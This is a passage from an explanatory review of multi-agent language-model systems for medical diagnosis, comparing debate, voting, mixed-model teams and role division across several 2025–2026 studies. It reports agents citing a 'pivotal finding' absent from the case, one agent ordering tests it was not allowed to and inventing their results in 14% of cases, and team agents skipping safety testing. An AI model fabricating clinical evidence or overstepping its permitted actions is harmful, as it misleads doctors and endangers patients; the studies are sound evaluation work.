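HealthcareAgent had the fewest failures of both kinds but was the least accurate, while MAC had the most invented findings and tied for the highest accuracy. This is partly because a system with more steps gives the auditor more chances to flag something, and HealthcareAgent has only one preliminary analysis. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be used to rank systems.

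Apart from HealthcareAgent, every system came within a percentage point of the single model overall. All five did better than the single model on MedXpertQA, by one to four points, and four of the five did slightly worse on MedQA. ColaCare's four-point gain on MedXpertQA amounts to 16 answers out of 400, and half of it came from DeepSeek-V3.2. With only 100 different questions in each set, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The systems exchanged thousands of extra messages, most of them agreeing, with almost no change in how often the answer was right.

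### Making one agent responsible for checking

Perhaps agents don't check the evidence because no particular agent is responsible for checking it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this outside diagnosis in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically or safely.

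In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 costs $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other.

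With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for the other two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles, so the gap didn't grow with capability in general.

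Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem they found. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to four once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and the language model that labelled these behaviours was given each run's result before labelling, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

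Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. When one coder was named safety lead and allowed to change any part of the program, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points. The safety lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models, but the combination worked with all of them.

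Each coder worked on one part of the program, whereas every agent in a MedQA group reads the whole vignette and can check all of it. Still, the failure of mutual review fits what the audit found in medicine, and the remedy would be easy to try. One agent would check every finding the others cite against the vignette, list any finding the proposed diagnosis doesn't explain, and be able to send the answer back. Unlike an assigned critic, it would not have to argue against an answer that passed. Neither study tested such an agent on diagnosis, and if it is another copy of the same model, it may overlook the same things.

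### What to show a doctor beside a unanimous answer

Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend that doctors treat a unanimous answer as a hypothesis. They want the system to show the evidence behind the answer, the votes, the reasons for any dissent, any changes between rounds, and any remaining contradictions. For the man with ALS, that information might fit in a short panel.

| Item | What the doctor might see |
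|---|---|
| Answers before the agents read each other's | Three for SOD1, two for SMN1 |
| Changes of answer | Two agents left SMN1 after a peer mentioned the upturned toe |
| Evidence, quoted from the record | Wasted right forearm, stiff right leg, upturned toe |
| Findings the answer doesn't explain | None for SOD1; the upturned toe for SMN1 |
| Conflicting reasons for the same answer | One agent still describes the disease as spinal muscular atrophy |
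| Models | Five copies of one model |

The opening answers matter because a final vote of five to nothing looks the same whether the agents agreed from the start or two of them switched to the majority's answer. Even five matching opening answers are weak evidence if they come from copies of one model, so the panel should name the models. The unexplained findings are probably the most useful item, because a doctor can examine the man's foot again in a few seconds but has no quick way to check a confidence score.

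The researchers did not test whether doctors make better decisions with this information, and a busy doctor may ignore a long panel. If a language model writes the panel by summarising the discussion, it may understate a conflict, as the agent in the lymph-node case did. An ordinary program can instead copy the opening answers and the changes from the log, and check that each quoted finding appears in the patient's record. It can't check a finding that an agent claims to see in a scan, so the doctor has to look at the image.

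## Does discussion beat a vote or a single model?

A discussion takes many more model calls than a single answer, so a fair test would compare it with other uses of the same amount of computing, such as having several models answer separately and counting their votes, or having one good model check its own work. In the audit by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, five of the six discussion systems came within a percentage point of a single model, but every group consisted of copies of one model. Groups that mix models may do better, since different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

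### Doctors from one company or from three

Yuan and colleagues tested this with MAC, the protocol with three doctor agents and a supervisor. The doctors ran either on one model or on three: OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The doctors had identical instructions, and the supervisor always ran on o4-mini. The cases came from 498 patients with rare diseases in the RareBench collection and the 165 journal cases in DiagnosisArena. The table gives the share of cases in which the right disease came first on the list or, in the middle column, in the top ten.

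| Who answered | Rare diseases, first | Rare diseases, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| One doctor of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

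The mixed team leads every column, but mostly by very little. On DiagnosisArena it got 60 cases right, and the three o4-mini doctors got 59. On rare diseases it ranked the right diagnosis first 1.7 percentage points more often than Gemini alone. The separate results for the three parts of RareBench add up to an even smaller lead, about five cases in 498, and Gemini alone was slightly ahead on the largest part, which has 370 cases. The mixed team had a larger lead in how often the right diagnosis appeared in its top ten, at five percentage points over Gemini alone.

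Several copies of one model working together sometimes did worse than a single copy. On the 88 cases in HMS, a RareBench set, Gemini alone had the right disease in its top ten 62 times, while three Gemini doctors together had it only 52 times. Yuan and colleagues think the copies reinforced each other's mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues did not test a vote on the three models' separate lists, so the mixed team's gain could come from having three different models rather than from discussion. A list of ten has room for each model's top diagnoses, and merging the lists might have produced much of the gain in the top ten. Yuan and colleagues say that earlier studies combining models from different companies used them as independent voters, but in one study they cite, *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (2024), the three models read each other's analyses before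 the vote.

The comparison also did not equalize computing, since a single model answered once while a team could talk for up to 13 turns. Using models from different companies did not raise the cost, though, since teams of three Gemini or three Claude doctors sometimes cost more than the mixed team.

### How much the supervisor contributes

On DiagnosisArena, Gemini went from 20.0% alone to 33.9% as a team of three, which looks like a triumph for discussion. But o4-mini supervised that team and wrote its final list, and o4-mini was easily the strongest single model on these cases, at 32.1%. All three one-company teams finished within four points of that score. Much of what the Gemini and Claude teams gained may simply be o4-mini's knowledge. (o4-mini also marked the answers, but when a separate matching program marked the rare-disease cases, the mixed team still ranked the right disease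 first most often.)

Yuan and colleagues tried other supervisors only on MME, a set of 40 rare-disease cases. The supervisor mattered a lot there too. Three o4-mini doctors ranked the right disease first in 6 cases under an o4-mini supervisor and in 13 under Gemini. The mixed team did so in 16 or 17 cases under every supervisor, two to six more than the best one-company team. This is decent evidence for mixing models, though the set is small.

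MME also contains the best sign that discussion itself can help. Claude alone ranked the right disease first in one case and o4-mini alone in four, but three Claude doctors under an o4-mini supervisor did so in 14. The models' separate scores don't explain this gain, though it could still come from making repeated attempts at a hard case, which one model can do alone.

### One diagnosis gained and another lost

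A patient in MME had a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The cause was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that leaves gaps in the ribs. The o4-mini doctor spoke first and missed it. The Gemini doctor ranked it third because of the chest shape, and the o4-mini doctor then ranked it first on its next turn. A team of three o4-mini doctors never found it.

This is a success for mixing models, but the published transcript has a flaw that Yuan and colleagues don't mention. The opening message describes only an abnormal chest. The agents at first mention gaps at the back of the ribs only as a typical feature of the syndrome, but late in the discussion the Gemini doctor welcomes them as a "pivotal finding" in this case. The Claude doctor accepts the finding, and the supervisor cites it as the basis for a unanimous diagnosis. The group already had the right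 disease at the top of its list, but it justified the diagnosis with evidence it had not been given.

In case HMS-12, by contrast, discussion removed a correct diagnosis. The patient had stretch marks, high uric acid and triglycerides, traces of blood in the urine and poor kidney function. The right diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. The o4-mini doctor put it first, as o4-mini also does when it works alone. The Gemini doctor then put it sixth and the Claude doctor left it out. Both favored hormonal and metabolic diseases, which also explain the stretch marks and the triglycerides. On its next turn the o4-mini doctor dropped the diagnosis, and no other agent restored it. The supervisor, also o4-mini, approved a final list without it.

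Yuan and colleagues also counted such gains and losses, treating a case as right if the disease appeared anywhere in the top ten (the top five on DiagnosisArena). On MME, they report that the mixed team gained nine cases and lost none against the strongest single model. Those figures fit a comparison with Claude, which got 17 cases right by this measure, but Gemini got 19, so the net gain over the best model is seven. On the other three sets, the mixed team lost between 7% and 14% of the cases that a simpler system had right. On HMS, the mixed team got 68 cases right and o4-mini got 67, so a doctor who switched from o4-mini to the team would get useful lists for almost the same number of patients, but not all the same patients.

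### When one agent knows more than the others

The o4-mini doctor in HMS-12 was the only one with the right answer, and its colleagues didn't recognise this. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied whether teams use their best member. They formed teams of four models of unequal strength, which each answered alone, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs they told the team which model had the most expertise on the question. Each percentage in the table is based on 100 questions.

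| Question set | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told who is best | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

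Pappu and colleagues' results are milder than their claim that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member "even when told who the expert is". The two percentages compare teams that had not been told who the expert was with the ceiling in the last column, which a team reaches only if it follows the right agent on every question, including lucky guesses. Those teams fell short of the best single model by two points or less on four sets and by about ten on MATH-500. Teams that had been told beat the best single model on four of the five sets. The researchers used the answer key to decide whom to name, so a hospital couldn't give its agents that hint.

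Discussion beat the plain vote on all five sets, unlike in most of the experiments by Choi and colleagues, whose agents were copies of one model. The gap in strength between teammates probably explains the different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and its three teammates 12.5% to 15%. The weaker models pulled the vote down to 14%, while discussion reached 28%. But GPT-5 alone did just as well with one answer, while the team needed at least 24. *Occam's Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in medicine, where adding mid-tier models to a strong one diluted its reasoning.

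Teams failed to follow a known expert on an older kind of task, in which people rank 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better. In the version set at sea, an agent given the US Coast Guard's reasoning about the items scored 20.0 alone. A team of four that included this agent scored 31.8, or 30.6 when the prompt named the expert and told the others to start from its ranking. Discussion itself did no harm, since four agents that all had the information scored 19.1.

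The agents compromised. In the moon version, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature, so a portable heater should not move up the list. Another agent replied that both sides had a point and proposed ranking the heater eighth. On two of the three tasks of this kind, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and larger teams did worse on all three. These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so stronger models may behave better.

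A group can't average two genes, such as SOD1 and SMN1, but it can average ranked lists. That may be what happened in HMS-12, where the right disease fell from first place to sixth and then off the list. Averaging dilutes an expert's view, but it also dilutes a saboteur's. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result hardly changed.

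### Revising alone or with peers

An agent in a discussion sees its peers' arguments and also gets a second chance to answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues found that a majority vote of GPT-4o agents was equally accurate whether the agents read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using ten copies of a small model. In one condition the agents read one another's answers and reasoning over three rounds, and in the other each agent revised its own answer alone. A plurality vote decided the result in both.

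| Model and questions | Debate | Revising alone | Tokens used by debate, relative to revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 2.2 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 2.8 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
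| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7 times |

Here the unequal computing strengthens the result, because the method that used less computing scored higher in every row, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, agents also did better when they read reasoning about unrelated problems than when they read their peers' reasoning about the actual problem. A single agent with ten times the usual output limit also matched or beat the debate. However, agents saw only about the first hundred words of each peer's reasoning, which may have removed useful arguments, and the exam questions covered subjects such as physics and accounting, not medicine.

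In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) found nearly the opposite with groups of three copies of the same model. They compared the vote before and after three rounds of debate on MMLU-Pro. In 6,525 debates between models that they ran themselves, discussion turned 251 right votes into wrong ones and 804 wrong votes into right ones, raising accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

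Part of this gain comes from ties. With three agents and up to ten options, all three agents may give different answers, in which case the scoring program takes the one that comes first in the alphabet. A debate that then gets two agents to agree on the right answer can count as a correction, even if one of them had that answer from the start. In the debates for which the researchers released full records, about a tenth of all votes were ties.

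A follow-up by the same team included agents that revised alone from the same opening answers. When ties counted as wrong, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. When ties earned partial credit, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. So most of the benefit of debate came from helping these agents settle on one answer. Ten agents tie less often than three, which may be why Bertalanič and Fortuna saw no such benefit. Li, Liu and Yuen leave open whether a single reasoning model would do as well with the same amount of computing.

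Debating only when the agents disagree can reduce computation. *MediHive*, a medical system without a central manager, starts a debate only if agreement on the first answers falls below a threshold such as 80%. This saves the most computation on easy questions, but it leaves mistakes that the agents share from the start uncorrected. Stopping after one round is less promising, because 253 correct votes collapsed in Li, Liu and Yuen's full set of debates, and 149 of them first collapsed in round one.

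### Giving the agents different jobs

Agents can also divide the work instead of all answering the same question. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) used records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. One agent requested tests, a second interpreted the laboratory results and a third made the diagnosis. They passed their work along without discussing it.

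A team that combined the best model for each job was right in 67.7% of the test cases, compared with 75.6% for the best single model and 77.4% for the best of the other teams. That other team used two of the same three models, but had GPT-4o make the diagnosis and Gemini 2.0 Flash request the tests.

The team of best components failed mainly at handoffs between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped requesting tests too early. Gemini then tried to order the missing tests itself, which it wasn't allowed to do, and made up the results in 14% of cases. The selection rule may have encouraged the early stopping, because it rewarded a model for covering the recommended kinds of test with few requests. That score had no significant correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

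The teams were cheaper to run than the single models in 77% of pairings but more accurate in only 53%. The best team beat the best single model by 1.8 points, but this overstates the teams' advantage because Bedi and colleagues tested 26 teams and only eight single models, which gave teams more chances at a high score.

The strongest recent result for a team comes from Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Med*. Their agents start with a patient's main complaint and must ask for everything else, one question or test at a time. Three specialists may ask only about medical history, laboratory tests or imaging, respectively, and share everything they learn. A fourth agent investigates the same patient separately and may ask about anything. The system then merges the specialists' list of five diagnoses with the fourth agent's list, giving each diagnosis *d* the score

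$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{\text{lists containing } d} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank of } d}$$

A diagnosis ranked first on only one list scores 1/61, or 0.016, while one ranked fifth on both scores 2/65, or 0.031. Every diagnosis that appears on both lists therefore ranks above those that appear on only one.

All results in the table are from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 500 hospital cases. Accuracy is the average of how often the top five diagnoses include the right disease category and how often they include the right broader group.

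| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One model that sees only the complaint | 31.4% | 318 |
| One agent | 37.0% | 12,347 |
| Discussion (MAC) | 36.2% | 62,163 |
| Three separate agents, lists merged | 35.5% | 36,895 |
| Four separate agents, lists merged | 38.3% | 49,193 |
| STAGE-Med | 43.6% | 26,583 |

STAGE-Med was significantly better than every other method in the table and used less than half as many tokens as the discussion, but about twice as many as the single agent. Its four agents could also make up to 24 requests between them, while the single agent could make six. Li, Pu and colleagues didn't test the single agent with 24 requests, but three separate agents with 24 requests each reached only 38.0%, so extra requests are unlikely to explain the gain.

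But this result supports using several agents more than it supports discussion. The three specialists scored 38.4% without the fourth agent, and the fourth agent scored 34.5% without them. Merging their two separately produced lists raised the score to 43.6%, and this is close to what supporters of voting recommend. Merging the lists of three agents that all worked in the same way brought no improvement over one agent. The gain seems to depend on the two investigations taking different routes to a diagnosis.

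### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Each specialist in STAGE-Med gathers part of the evidence, like the two who examined only the arm or only the leg of the man with ALS. But the system shares every finding automatically, so the specialists never have to decide what to tell each other. Sharing also added little. An agent that could ask only about medical history scored 36.8% by itself, 1.6 points below the three specialists together.

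In *An LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Debate System for Mendelian Diseases* (2025), a knowledge agent and a data agent, both running on GPT-4, each rank the genes that might cause a patient's inherited disease. A debate agent then makes the final ranking, which was significantly more accurate than theirs. In some cases it put the right gene first when neither of the other two had, which no vote on their first choices could have done. In many other cases, all three agents missed it.

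Pappu and colleagues tested more directly whether agents share what they know. Four agents had to rank four candidates for student president. The facts they all received pointed to the wrong candidate, and each agent also had private facts about one candidate. The team could find the right order only by combining the private facts. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Pappu and colleagues cite a set of 65 such tasks on which leading models failed in much the same way as people do.

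An agent that had all the facts made an average error of 2.6 places, out of a possible 8. When the private facts were split among four agents, the team's error was 5.0, the same as the average for a random order. The error fell to 3.8 when the prompt listed which agent had private facts about each candidate and told the team to give that agent's views on the candidate more weight. A hospital could easily do the same for a group of diagnostic agents, because it knows which agent has read the scan and which has read the notes on the patient's foot.
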